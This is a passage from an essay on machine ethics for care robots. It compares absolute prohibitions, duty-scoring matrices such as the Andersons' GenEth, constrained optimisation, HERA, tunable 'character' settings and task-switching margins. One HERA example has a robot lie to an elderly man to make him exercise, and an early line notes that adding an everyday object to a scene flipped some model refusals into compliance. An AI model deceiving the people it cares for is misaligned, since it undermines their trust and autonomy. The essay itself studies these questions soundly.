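Even if Dancy is right about morality, robots may still need rules. In "Moral Particularism: Wrong and Bad" (2000), the philosopher Brad Hooker argues that people need to be able to predict and trust one another, and that it would be hard to rely on a known particularist's promise. Dancy answers that people who judge case by case can be quite predictable. Residents can often predict what a nurse they have known for years will do, but today's robots are much less predictable. Lin and colleagues found that adding an everyday object to a scene could turn some of a model's refusals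 into compliance, which a resident could hardly be expected to foresee.

How often the robot misjudges things matters as much as how often an absolute rule is wrong. Suppose a ban on carrying boiling liquid within a metre of anyone gives the wrong answer in 1 case out of 200, while a robot using its own judgement gets 1 in 50 wrong. The ban makes a quarter as many mistakes, so it is the better choice unless its mistakes are, on average, more than four times as harmful. As robots' judgement improves, fewer absolute rules will pass this test, and designers should expect to remove some.

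### What belongs on the list

A prohibition is most reliable when the robot can directly measure what it forbids, the harm is serious, exceptions are rare, and obeying it leaves the robot doing something safe. A limit on grip force usually meets all these conditions. ElliQ's ban on financial data does too, since the worst result is usually that the user has to check her own bank balance. A ban on entering a bathroom is easy to enforce, but the designers should at least have the robot call a person if someone inside has fallen. "Never leave a resident in distress" doesn't belong on the list, because the robot would have to guess who is in distress, and two people may be in distress at the same time.

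The designers also need to decide what the robot does when a prohibition blocks its current action. If the rule against approaching an unsteady person with hot liquid takes effect halfway down the corridor, the robot might put the bowl on a shelf, back away or hold still, and the right choice depends on where it is. Designers can easily leave this out because a rule can look complete when it names only the forbidden act.

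A good list of prohibitions lets a manufacturer promise that the robot will never squeeze harder than a stated force, and an inspector can check that promise. The list is not enough to promise that the robot will treat residents well. In the corridor, it can keep hot soup away from the woman at the rail, but getting someone to her before she falls depends on how the robot weighs her need against those of the caller and the resident waiting for lunch.

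## Turning duties into a ranking of actions

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson spent more than a decade developing a way for a robot to weigh competing needs. With the roboticist Vincent Berenz, they installed it in Nao, a small humanoid robot, and published enough of the numbers for readers to check how the robot chooses its actions.

### The eldercare robot's action matrix

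In *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz describe a robot that looks after one patient and has ten perceptions, six actions and seven duties. It perceives whether its battery is low or full, whether a medication reminder is due, and whether it has already reminded or warned the patient. It also perceives whether the patient has refused medication, ignored a warning, stayed still for a long time, is engaged, or has had no interaction.

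The robot uses its perceptions to fill in an action matrix, a table that scores how far each action satisfies or violates each duty at that moment. A positive score means that the action satisfies the duty, a negative score means that it violates it, and zero means neither. In the published example, the robot chooses to remind the patient about her medicine:

| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready | Avoid harm | Do good | Avoid non-interaction | Respect autonomy | Prevent immobility | Sum |
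|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Remind | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Engage | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Warn | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Notify | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −4 |
| Seek task | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The last column adds up each action's scores, giving every duty equal weight. The robot does not use these sums. If it did, charging, reminding and seeking a task would tie at −1, and it would have no reason to pick one over the others.

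Engaging, warning and notifying lose to charging however much weight each duty has, because charging does at least as well as each of them on every duty and better on at least one. Choosing among charging, reminding and seeking a task involves trade-offs. Reminding does better than charging by 2 on commitments but worse by 2 on readiness, and better than seeking a task by 2 on commitments but worse by 2 on doing good. The robot reminds the patient because its principle gives priority to the commitment in both comparisons, which is a moral judgement that somebody had to supply.

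A robot's choice can depend on how it prioritizes commitments. Suppose, in an invented variation of the published case, that the battery is lower, so charging scores 2 for readiness instead of 1. A robot that added up the scores would charge, since the new sum is 0. A robot that always put commitments first would still give the reminder, however low its battery was. A third robot might accept a loss of up to 2 on readiness for the sake of a commitment. It would give the reminder in the published case but charge in this one, where the loss is 3. The Andersons' principle has this third form.

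Ranking actions also helps in cases where a list of prohibitions gives no guidance. Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, imagine a robot called ETHEL that reminds a resident to take his medicine while he is busy talking. He says he will take it later, and ETHEL accepts this because little is at stake yet. By the second reminder, a doctor has indicated that the resident will soon be in a lot of pain without the medicine. His behaviour has hardly changed, but the expected pain has changed the scores, so when he ignores ETHEL again, it goes to find a nurse.

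The published matrix would need more work to handle the corridor, because it describes only one patient and none of its duties is about fairness. *Robot Be Good*, the Andersons' *Scientific American* article on an earlier version of the robot, includes a hypothetical dispute over a television remote, which the robot gives to the resident who missed her programme the day before. To make that choice, a robot would need a separate set of scores for each resident and a duty to take turns.

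### How GenEth learns a principle

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that derives the robot's priorities from cases on which ethicists agree, so the Andersons did not write them by hand. For each case, an ethicist compares two actions, names the features that matter, scores both actions on them and says which action is better. The program then subtracts the worse action's scores from the better one's.

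When a patient refuses her medicine, a robot can tell an overseer or tell no one. If telling an overseer scores 1 for avoiding harm and −1 for respecting autonomy, and telling no one scores −1 and 1, subtracting the second pair from the first gives (2, −2). If the ethicist thinks avoiding harm matters more here, GenEth stores (2, −2) as a correct preference and the reverse, (−2, 2), as an incorrect one.

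A principle consists of one or more clauses, each setting a minimum difference for some of the duties:

Prefer A to B if (Δ₁ ≥ v₁ and Δ₂ ≥ v₂ and …) or (another set of minimums) or …

Here Δ is A's score on a duty minus B's score, and v is the minimum. A negative minimum allows A to score lower than B on that duty, but only by that amount. GenEth starts with a principle that accepts every preference, then raises the minimums until the principle accepts no incorrect ones. If this also excludes a correct preference, GenEth adds a new clause.

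The Andersons illustrate this with a car that can take over from its driver. In their first case, the driver changes lanes to avoid an object, and the car should not take over. The two options differ only in respect for the driver's autonomy, so a clause with one requirement is enough: the preferred action must not be worse by more than 1 on autonomy. In the second case, the driver is drifting in and out of his lane for no apparent reason, and the car should take over. Taking over is better by 2 on staying in lane and worse by 2 on autonomy, so the first clause gives the wrong answer. GenEth tightens that clause by also requiring that the action not be worse by more than 1 on staying in lane, and adds a second clause that accepts any action at least 1 better on staying in lane.

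Sometimes two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts. GenEth flags the contradiction, and the ethicist has to either name another feature that distinguishes the cases or use a finer scale.

For medication, GenEth produced a principle with three clauses. The robot should notify an overseer if notifying scores at least 1 higher than not notifying on avoiding harm, or at least 3 higher on benefit to the patient. It should also notify if doing so scores no more than 1 lower on avoiding harm, 3 lower on benefit and 1 lower on autonomy. Notifying against a patient's wishes usually scores 2 lower on autonomy, so the third clause rarely applies in those cases. In practice, the robot overrides a patient's refusal if doing so prevents harm or secures a large benefit, but a benefit of 1 or 2 is not enough.

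The Andersons proved in 2006 that fixed weights cannot capture how duties interact, and no set of fixed weights could produce the medication principle. Under that principle, an advantage of 1 on harm outweighs a disadvantage of 4 on benefit, so harm would need more than four times the weight of benefit. But an advantage of 3 on benefit also outweighs a disadvantage of 2 on harm, which would require harm to have less than one and a half times the weight.

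The same two clauses can contradict each other. If one action is better than the alternative by 1 on harm and worse by 3 on benefit, the principle ranks each action above the other. This may never happen when the question is whether to notify somebody, because the action that prevents more harm usually also does more good. It could easily happen if a robot had to choose between preventing a minor harm to one resident and doing a lot of good for another. GenEth makes a principle only as specific as its cases require, so the principle can contradict itself in new cases. The Andersons treat its verdicts on new cases as provisional and expect further cases to refine them.

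To test the principles, the Andersons asked five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and driving. The ethicists gave the same answer as the system 123 times out of 140, or about 88%, and on every question a majority agreed with it.

These figures somewhat overstate the system's performance. One of the ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the system every time. Without her answers, the agreement rate falls to 95 out of 112, or about 85%. About 60% of the questions came from cases that GenEth had learned from, so they mostly tested whether other ethicists shared the original judgements.

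The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind about treatment. The Andersons think autonomous systems are unlikely to work in such a sensitive area. But a robot that gives medication reminders has to make nearly the same decision whenever someone says no.

### Doing a task within an ethical limit

Another approach keeps the robot's task separate from its ethics. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, express it as a constrained optimisation problem:

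Maximise V(π), subject to ρ(π)

A policy, π, specifies what the machine should do in every situation. V(π) is how well the policy is expected to perform the task, and ρ(π) is a test of whether the policy is moral. The machine looks for the best-performing policy among those that pass the test.

The usual alternative is to subtract points for bad behaviour from the task score. Svegliato and colleagues object that small changes to such a score can have large, unpredictable effects, and that it combines quantities that can't sensibly be converted into one another. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) similarly argues that when learning systems blend moral penalties with task rewards, the result belongs to neither morality nor ordinary rational choice.

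One version of the test, based on Ross's duties, assigns a penalty to each neglected duty and passes a policy if its expected total penalty stays within a set tolerance. Unlike the Andersons' robot, which sorts its actions by their current scores, this system accounts for later penalties, so it could in principle avoid carrying soup into a crowded corridor where every later option would be bad.

Svegliato and colleagues call the loss in task performance the price of morality. It is the largest difference, across all situations, between the value of the best moral policy and that of the best policy with no ethical test. They measured it with a simulated self-driving car on three journeys. The car's duties were not to drive too slowly on quiet roads and not to drive too fast for the number of pedestrians. Its task was to arrive quickly, so the price mainly reflects lost time:

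| Constraint on the car | Journey 1 | Journey 2 | Journey 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Duties, tolerance of 9 | 7.91% | 7.15% | 18.87% |
| Duties, tolerance of 6 | 11.96% | 11.80% | 21.37% |
| Duties, tolerance of 3 | 16.07% | 16.52% | 24.30% |
| Absolute ban on hazardous or inconsiderate speeds | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |

A manager can use these numbers to see how much performance is lost at each degree of strictness. The method may also reduce mistakes. Seven experts in planning and robotics tried two ways of making the car follow a set of moral requirements. When they wrote the requirements as a separate constraint, all their policies met the requirements, and the work took 24 minutes on average. When they adjusted the car's rewards instead, the work took 45 minutes, and most of the policies were either immoral or needlessly slow.

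A care robot's task is harder to separate from its ethics. When the robot delivers lunch, it is doing its task and also keeping a promise to a hungry person. If designers count the delivery only as task performance, any permitted policy that speeds up deliveries looks better, and the resident's claim to her lunch gets no more weight than the efficiency of the rounds.

The tolerance can also be unfair. It limits the expected total of neglected duties, but all of the neglect could fall on one patient resident. Designers could give each resident a separate limit, but there might then be no policy that satisfies them all. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system unrealizable and advise its developers to reconsider the design.

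### Several moral theories, one situation

The designs so far use one way of weighing duties, whereas HERA, a software library for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents", applies several moral theories to the same description of a situation. In *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel describe each situation with a causal model, which lists the available actions, their consequences, what causes what, what the robot intends, and how good or bad each consequence is.

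In one example, a robot has to motivate the elderly Mr. Smith to exercise. One option is to tell him, falsely, that the robot will go to the junkyard if it fails. The lie would give him a false belief, which is worth −1, but that belief would motivate him to exercise and so make him healthy, which is worth 5. Staying unhealthy is worth −5.

HERA's three main principles give three different answers:

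- The utilitarian principle permits only the action with the highest total. Lying scores 5 − 1 = 4, so the robot must lie.
- The principle of double effect allows bad side effects but not bad means. The robot would use the false belief to make Mr. Smith healthy, so it may not lie.
- The Pareto principle rules out an action only if another does at least as well in every respect and better in some. Lying is better for his health and worse for his beliefs, so the robot may lie or not.

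Lindner and colleagues regard such disagreement as useful information. An action that passes several tests will probably be acceptable to more people, and a robot whose tests conflict can hesitate and ask someone. Here the tests conflict over whether good results can justify deceiving him, a question most care homes would want a person to answer.

HERA is less useful when a robot has to choose between residents, because its models do not represent separate people. It cannot distinguish harming someone and compensating her from harming her and compensating her neighbour. People also have to write the models, though Lindner and colleagues suggest that robots could learn some of the values by watching what people praise and condemn.

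In the demonstration, a robot does not know whether it is good to bake a cake or to kill three people, and it starts by treating every combination of answers as equally likely. It then sees someone praise a cake and someone condemn a killing. Under the utilitarian principle, it is now 80% confident that it may bake the cake and still 20% confident that it may kill three people. The example is deliberately silly, but it is another good reason to fix the most serious prohibitions so that nothing the robot learns can change them.

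### A robot with adjustable priorities

Care homes may have different priorities, and rebuilding the robot for each home would be expensive. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024) proposes a robot whose "character" people can adjust. Three settings control how much weight the robot gives to the resident's autonomy, how much it gives to her wellbeing, and how much risk it will accept.

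The designers tested their system in simulation with a resident who keeps postponing a medication reminder, then acknowledges it without taking the medicine. The robot can report this to a care worker, record it and move on, or remind her again. On their scale for autonomy, recording scores 0.5 and reporting scores −0.7, the same as disobeying her. Each further reminder scores 0.1 lower than the one before.

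The robot also has fixed rules, one of which requires it to report a resident who acknowledges a reminder and then does not take the medicine. It may break a rule only if the action fits its character settings and the most similar cases in its memory support the action. An elder-care practitioner with more than ten years' experience judged those cases.

Ramanayake and Nallur compared robots with four different characters in six cases, varying how important the medicine was and whether the resident had already missed two doses. All four robots alerted the care worker at the same point when the stakes were high, either because the medicine was something like insulin or because the resident had already missed two doses of something like blood-pressure medicine.

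The characters differed more over a painkiller when she had missed no doses. A robot set to value autonomy and tolerate risk reminded her a few times and then recorded the refusal. One set to value wellbeing told the care worker. Valuing autonomy and avoiding risk both sound sensible, but a robot set to do both kept nagging her, since it would neither report her nor risk letting the matter drop.

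Two ethicists rated the robots' behaviour from 1 to 5. Only one of their 48 ratings was below 3, for another robot that kept repeating its request. However, the ethicists had to take each robot's character into account, so the ratings partly measure whether the robots stayed in character. This makes them weaker evidence that a resident should have to live with these robots. For example, one ethicist gave two autonomy-focused robots a middling score for alerting the care worker, explaining that they should have defended autonomy more, even against expert opinion.

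The settings are also too crude for some residents. Ramanayake and Nallur acknowledge that no combination would make the robot strict about a less important medicine and relaxed about a more important one. A woman in constant pain might want this if she insists on help with her painkillers but cares little about her blood pressure medicine. The home could add her preferences to the robot's stored cases, but they would take effect only within the limits of its character.

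### Where the priorities come from

Ethicists and one practitioner supplied the judgements in these designs. For *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) instead asked people in a Swiss nursing home about a planned robot that would fetch residents and accompany them to therapy. They held interviews and two focus groups with 23 people: five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. In the interviews, people explained what mattered at each step and chose the three most important values from 14 cards.

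If a resident refuses to go to therapy, her autonomy conflicts with the duty to look after her. All the groups agreed that the robot should accept her decision, but every group except the residents wanted it to try to motivate her first. One relative said the robot "should motivate but not decide". Staff also wanted it to tell them about refusals so that they could step in.

People disagreed more about the way back. Some residents wanted to return to their rooms alone, one of them to avoid burdening the robot. Caregivers worried about falls and about having to search for people who got lost, and one said that in this situation "safety comes first". Zhong and Schmiedel side mostly with the residents. They suggest the robot try to negotiate, accept the resident's decision, and notify staff. This may not work for residents who can no longer judge the danger, and Zhong and Schmiedel admit that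 how much autonomy to allow them is an open question.

Designers should not weight a value by how often people mention it. In the study, competence came up most often and autonomy ranked well below it, yet autonomy took priority over care when the two conflicted. Zhong and Schmiedel think people mentioned autonomy less because it mattered mostly when someone refused therapy, whereas safety mattered throughout. Asking about particular conflicts, like the cases GenEth learns from, therefore gives designers better information than a general ranking does.

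The ranking also depends on whom researchers ask. According to Zhong and Schmiedel, earlier focus groups of older people and carers put autonomy first unless safety was at risk, much as in the Swiss home. But when another team asked experts from the care and robot industries to rank the social benefits of care robots, they put technological innovation near the top and autonomy near the bottom. A manufacturer that consulted only its own industry could therefore get quite different priorities. The Swiss findings come from one small home, so they cannot settle the ranking for other countries, or even for other homes nearby.

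### Values with no common scale

Many philosophers think that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can measure them. A test from Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) illustrates this. Suppose a resident could spend the afternoon on a video call with her sister or alone with a book, and thinks neither is better. If the two were exactly equal, any small improvement to one, such as a slightly clearer picture on the call, would make it the better choice. But often she would still think neither is better, and then no pair of numbers can represent her view, because two numbers must either be equal or have one higher than the other.

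This is a strong objection to adding up scores, but robots can use the Pareto principle to rank actions without a common scale. Applied to the Andersons' matrix, the principle eliminates engaging, warning and notifying, because charging is at least as good on every duty. Charging, reminding and seeking a task remain, so the robot still needs a way to choose among them.

*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) ranks values in strict order, so a lower value matters only when the higher ones are tied. This avoids having to decide how much of one value to trade for another, but even the smallest gain in the top value outweighs any loss in the lower ones, as with the robot that would keep its commitments until its battery died. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) uses a partial order, which ranks some reasons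 above others and can leave the rest unranked. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) offers algorithms for balancing goals that different moral theories measure on incomparable scales.

GenEth's minimum differences are a reasonable compromise. An ethicist has to judge only whether this much harm matters more than this much autonomy in a particular case, not what a unit of autonomy is worth in every case. People make such judgements all the time. Some comparisons will remain unsettled. When only one person is affected, as with the call and the book, the robot can ask her which she prefers. When two residents have competing claims, taking turns is fairer than choosing between them on the basis of a made-up difference in score.

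### Judgements hidden in the scores

A matrix can make a choice look more objective than it is. In the published example, reminding the patient to take her medicine scores −1 for doing good. A nurse might think that the reminder does the patient good and score it 1. With that one change, reminding would match or beat seeking a task on every duty, and the robot would no longer need a moral principle that ranks commitments against doing good to choose between the two actions.

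The designers also disagree with people in care homes about how notifying someone affects a resident's autonomy. Notifying scores −2 in the Andersons' matrix, the lowest score in the table, and Ramanayake and Nallur treat it as equivalent to disobeying the resident. In Zhong and Schmiedel's proposals, it is the compromise that lets the resident keep her decision. All three views are defensible, depending on what staff do once they know.

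Some of the judgements come from people who may not realise they are making them. In the earlier version of the Andersons' robot, an overseer, typically a doctor, entered when each medicine was due, the most harm that missing it could cause and how long that harm would take. The overseer also entered the most good the medicine could do and how soon that good would be lost. The robot calculated its duties from these figures, according to Scientific American. If a cautious doctor enters a high figure for harm, the robot will override refusals sooner, although its moral principle is the same.

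A duty with no column in the matrix has no effect on the ranking. Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care*, reviewed 248 publications and found at least 60 broad ethical aspects. They do not claim that all deserve equal attention, and many could not sensibly become columns. But the Andersons' seven duties omit privacy, which worried every group in the Swiss home.

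In reply, the Andersons can at least trace each clause of a GenEth principle to the cases behind it and use those cases to justify what the robot did. Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018) developed a formal account of how the robot's knowledge can justify and explain its decisions. This traceability is an advantage over a large neural network, and over a tired nurse who cannot remember why she went to one room first. But a resident given an explanation that starts from the scores learns why the robot chose reminding her over charging, not why somebody thought a reminder would do her no good. A care home should therefore ask for a record of who set each score and what information they used.

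### Experts who disagree

GenEth needs cases on which ethicists agree, but ethicists often disagree. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, expect consensus in many areas where robots are likely to work. They argue that people agree more readily about how machines should treat us than about how we should treat one another. Where ethicists do disagree, the Andersons say machines should not decide. GenEth can also show whether they disagree about which features matter, how far each is present, or how much weight each deserves.

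This policy works well for a decision that a robot can leave to someone else. If ethicists cannot agree whether the robot should lie to Mr. Smith, it can tell the truth and mention the problem to his family. The policy works less well in the corridor, because the robot affects the residents whatever it does, and the home has to choose the robot's behaviour even if ethicists disagree.

Even if ethicists agreed on a ranking, the people who live and work in the home would have a better right to settle it. Five ethicists might all think that a steady resident may walk back from therapy alone, while the caregivers who would have to look for her disagree. The caregivers may know something about the building that the ethicists do not, such as which door sticks. They also have an interest in avoiding extra work, and the resident has an interest in walking without an escort. Ethicists can help sort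 out these claims. In practice, each resident could agree with staff beforehand on when she may walk back alone, and the robot could then use different priorities for different residents.

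## Deciding in time when requests collide

Even after a home has settled each resident's priorities, the robot has to apply them as the scene changes. An action matrix like the Andersons' scores the available actions at a single moment. By the time the robot has filled one in for the corridor, the woman may have let go of the rail, or the caller may have gone quiet. The robot may also be uncertain about what it senses, since a thump from the side room could be a fallen person or a dropped book.

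Deciding and changing tasks both take time. A robot that travels at 0.8 metres per second loses 1.2 metres of progress if it stops for 1.5 seconds to think, and it must put the soup down before it can help the woman. But a robot that hurries to avoid helping too late may miss a fact that should have changed its choice.

### Knowing which facts matter

In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrates both dangers with three imaginary robots. R1 learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is also on the wagon. R1 had that information, but it had not worked out that moving the wagon would also move the bomb.

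Its designers then build R1D1, which works out the side effects of an action before acting. The bomb goes off just after R1D1 has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. Their last model, R2D1, can tell relevant side effects from irrelevant ones. Its bomb also goes off while it sits outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant side effects to a list of things to ignore.

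Philosophers call this difficulty the frame problem. It began as a narrower puzzle in logic, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains. A programmer who describes actions in formal logic must also state what each action leaves unchanged, for example that moving a cup does not change its colour. With M actions and N properties, this takes almost M × N extra statements. The Andersons' eldercare robot, with six actions and ten perceptions, would need at most 60. A robot with 200 actions and 5,000 facts about a building could need nearly a million. Logicians have more or less solved this version with methods that assume nothing changes unless there is evidence that it does.

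Philosophers still disagree about how a machine can pick out the facts that bear on a decision. Which facts are relevant depends on the situation. A rug by the wall doesn't matter to a robot carrying soup past it, but it does matter if a woman at the handrail is about to step backwards onto it. A programmer could list which facts count in which situations, but the robot would first have to recognise the situation, which requires knowing which facts to look at. Hubert Dreyfus thought this regress made the whole approach unworkable.

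One reply is that people also stop thinking too early and make mistakes, so it is acceptable for a robot to do the same. Jerry Fodor objected that this does not settle when to stop. His objection matters if the aim is to explain intelligence, but a designer can try several stopping points and keep the one that does the least harm. Language models have made the problem less severe, since they often bring up the relevant fact without searching through a list.

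Another shortcut is to give the robot a script of how a familiar activity usually goes, so that it attends only to what normally matters. Dennett thinks such systems do well until events depart from the script, and then recover badly. A robot following a lunch-delivery script would attend to doors, trays and room numbers, and might treat the woman at the rail as an obstacle.

Dennett suggests that people can manage with fairly sloppy planning partly because they keep checking their progress. Robots can also check theirs, many times a minute. But a team in Bristol found that frequent checking can make a robot keep changing its decision.

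### A robot that looks ten seconds ahead

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) tested a robot that simulates its possible actions before choosing one. Winfield calls this robot an explicit ethical agent. They used small wheeled robots in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres, with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. The ethical robot, A, had the hole's position. A second robot, H, stood in for a person who was heading for the hole and had not seen it. A could save H by driving into its path, because H would then turn away to avoid a collision.

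Winfield and colleagues explain the decision with a simplified case in which A has four options. They score danger from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal:

| A's action | Danger to A | Danger to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right, into the person's path | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever A does, A chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it chooses the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here, A goes right and risks a low-speed collision, although two of its other options would have kept it safe.

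The actual robot compared about 30 actions, the number it had time to simulate. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, and A renewed its predictions every half second, so the simulator could cover 0.5 × 600 = 300 seconds of movement per update. Simulating each action 10 seconds ahead allowed 300 ÷ 10 = 30 actions, and doubling that to 20 seconds would have reduced the number to 15.

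A predicted that H would keep moving in a straight line at the same speed. This was not quite accurate, but each new simulation started from H's latest position, so the errors shrank as A approached. A rescued H in every run.

The researchers then added another robot, H2, heading for the hole at the same time as H. They deliberately gave A no rule for choosing which to rescue, partly because they thought ethicists should choose the rule. In 33 runs, A rescued one robot 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times.

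Winfield's account, Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), says there was clearly time to rescue one. But A would start towards one robot, detect the other and switch targets, and by then it could reach neither. Chance helped in the successful runs, because the robots never started in exactly the same places or at the same moment. A sometimes detected one danger first and was on its way before the other appeared.

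A rescued one robot in 16 of the 33 runs and both in 3, for a total of 22 rescues. It had always succeeded with a single robot in danger, so even a crude rule like "go to the one on the left" would probably have produced at least 33. Winfield and colleagues are right that choosing whom to save is an ethical question, but choosing either robot would have been better than choosing neither. A care home should settle how its robot will choose before putting it into service.

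The experiment is a proof of principle. The simulation ran on a laptop outside the robot, a tracking system supplied everyone's position, and A could not have responded to changes in the arena that its programmers had not included. The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, whom Winfield quotes on Robohub, thought it fair to say that the robot attended to one kind of moral consideration, the consequences of its actions, but did not think this showed that it could choose the right action all things considered. A care robot would have worse information and more kinds of claim to weigh, so ties and near-ties could easily be harder to recognise.

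### Sticking with a choice

Wavering is a common fault in robot planning. Howard (2025), in *The Irrational Machine*, attributes it and similar faults mainly to near-ties between plans, frequent replanning without commitment, and either poor visibility or priorities that drift with factors such as battery level. He also describes paralysis, in which a robot keeps planning because waiting a moment longer always looks slightly better than committing. His examples come from a simple grid world, but the Bristol runs show that wavering, at least, happens in real machines.

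One of Howard's remedies is a switching margin, which engineers also call hysteresis. The robot changes task only if the new one is better by more than a set amount:

Score of new task − score of current task > margin

Suppose the robot has put the soup down and is on its way to the woman at the rail. It scores her need and the caller's once a second, and for the first four seconds the small differences are only errors in its sensing. From the fifth second, the caller really does need help more. With these invented scores, the robot heads for:

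| Second | Woman's score | Caller's score | With no margin | With a margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 5.8 | Woman | Woman |
| 2 | 5.9 | 6.2 | Caller | Woman |
| 3 | 6.1 | 5.9 | Woman | Woman |
| 4 | 6.0 | 6.1 | Caller | Woman |
| 5 | 6.0 | 6.5 | Caller | Woman |
| 6 | 6.0 | 6.9 | Caller | Woman |
| 7 | 6.0 | 7.3 | Caller | Caller |

Without a margin, the robot turns round three times in the first four seconds. If the scores had stayed close, it might have kept turning and reached nobody. With a margin of 1, it turns only once, but two seconds after the caller's need became greater. It then spends two more seconds retracing its path, so the caller waits four seconds longer than if the robot had turned at once.

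The length of the delay depends on how fast the difference grows. If it grows by 0.4 points a second, a margin of 1 delays the robot by 2.5 seconds. If it grows by 0.05 points a second, the delay is 20 seconds. If it levels off at 0.9, the robot never switches. But if the robot hears a crash and the caller's score jumps to 9, the robot changes course at the next check. A margin therefore does little harm in sudden emergencies and the most harm when someone gets worse gradually, as when a resident slowly becomes short of breath.

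The margin has to be larger than the usual errors in the scores, or it will not stop the wavering. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that such a margin guarantees a minimum time between switches, provided the score changes smoothly. With a margin of 1 in each direction, the difference has to move by 2 points before the robot turns back. If it can change by at most 0.5 points a second, that takes at least four seconds. Scores based on cameras can jump when a person disappears behind a linen trolley, so the guarantee is weaker in a real corridor.

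Some researchers let the robot learn how reluctant to be to switch tasks. In *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026), the penalty for switching is how much better the current task is than the best alternative. This discourages a robot from dropping a task that is clearly best. But the penalty is zero when two tasks are equally good, so it probably would not have stopped the wavering in Bristol, though a fixed margin would have.

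Robots can also persist for too long. In *Flexible latching*, Rohlfshagen and Bryson (2010) compared three ways for simulated animals to divide their time between eating, drinking, grooming one another and exploring. Animals that stopped eating as soon as they were no longer hungry soon had to eat again, and spent much of their time going back and forth between food and water. Animals that always continued until they were full avoided this, but handled interruptions badly. If its grooming partner left, such an animal might spend five minutes pursuing another when it had needed only five more seconds of grooming.

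Rohlfshagen and Bryson's solution is an extra threshold that applies after an interruption. Suppose an animal starts eating when its energy falls below 20 and normally continues until it reaches 80. With the extra threshold at 50, an animal interrupted at 60 moves on to something else, while one interrupted at 40 goes back to eating. They report that this made the animals much more efficient and took very little extra code. Similarly, if a visitor interrupts a resident who has done nine of her ten exercises, a care robot could count the session as finished and go where someone needs it more.

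A switching margin is also a moral setting, because it favours whoever the robot is already helping. Some favour is justified because a woman who sees the robot coming may stop calling for the nurse, or let go of the rail to reach for the robot. If it then turns away, she could be worse off than if it had never set out. That is a good reason for a margin when both needs are moderate, but a poor reason to make someone with a life-threatening problem wait. Designers could use a smaller margin, or none, when the new request involves a serious danger.

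### Negotiating inside one robot

A margin is only as reliable as the scores it compares. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) takes its scores from users' views about who should go first. In its example, a robot in a shopping mall is guiding Alice, who has a small child with her and urgently needs a bathroom. Bob, who is elderly, interrupts to ask the way to the pharmacy.

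Both have registered through an app and ranked several reasons for giving someone precedence, from 1 to 5:

| Give precedence to | Alice's rank | Bob's rank |
|---|---|---|
| People with a small child | 4 | 5 |
| Elderly people | 2 | 4 |
| Disabled people | 2 | 3 |
| People in urgency | 3 | 3 |
| People with health conditions | 5 | 3 |
| People with crowd anxiety | 3 | 1 |

Only the conditions that apply at the moment count. For Alice these are the child and the urgency, and for Bob it is being elderly. The robot adds up the ranks for each request, once with Alice's profile and once with Bob's:

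| Profile | Alice's request | Bob's request |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's | 4 + 3 = 7 | 2 |
| Bob's | 5 + 3 = 8 | 4 |

Both profiles favour Alice. The robot reaches this result by playing both sides of a negotiation. An offer consists of one user's goal and some of the conditions that support it, and each new offer from the same side adds one more condition. The person interrupting always goes first. The other side accepts an offer if, by its own ranks, the conditions in the offer add up to more than all of its own conditions:

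Sender's disclosed conditions − all of receiver's conditions > 0, both scored with the receiver's ranks

Bob's side first cites the pharmacy and his old age. By Alice's ranks this comes to 2 − 7 = −5, so her side rejects it. If her side replies with the bathroom and the child, this comes to 5 − 4 = 1 by Bob's ranks, so his side accepts. The robot then keeps guiding Alice without having to mention the urgency.

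If neither side accepts the other's offer, the robot uses a built-in rule such as first come, first served. This would happen if Alice had no child with her and was in no hurry, but suffered from crowd anxiety. Bob's offer would come to 2 − 3 = −1 by Alice's ranks, and her offer would come to 1 − 4 = −3 by his, so both would refuse. Alice would keep the robot because she was there first. Laws and recognised emergencies override the negotiation at any point.

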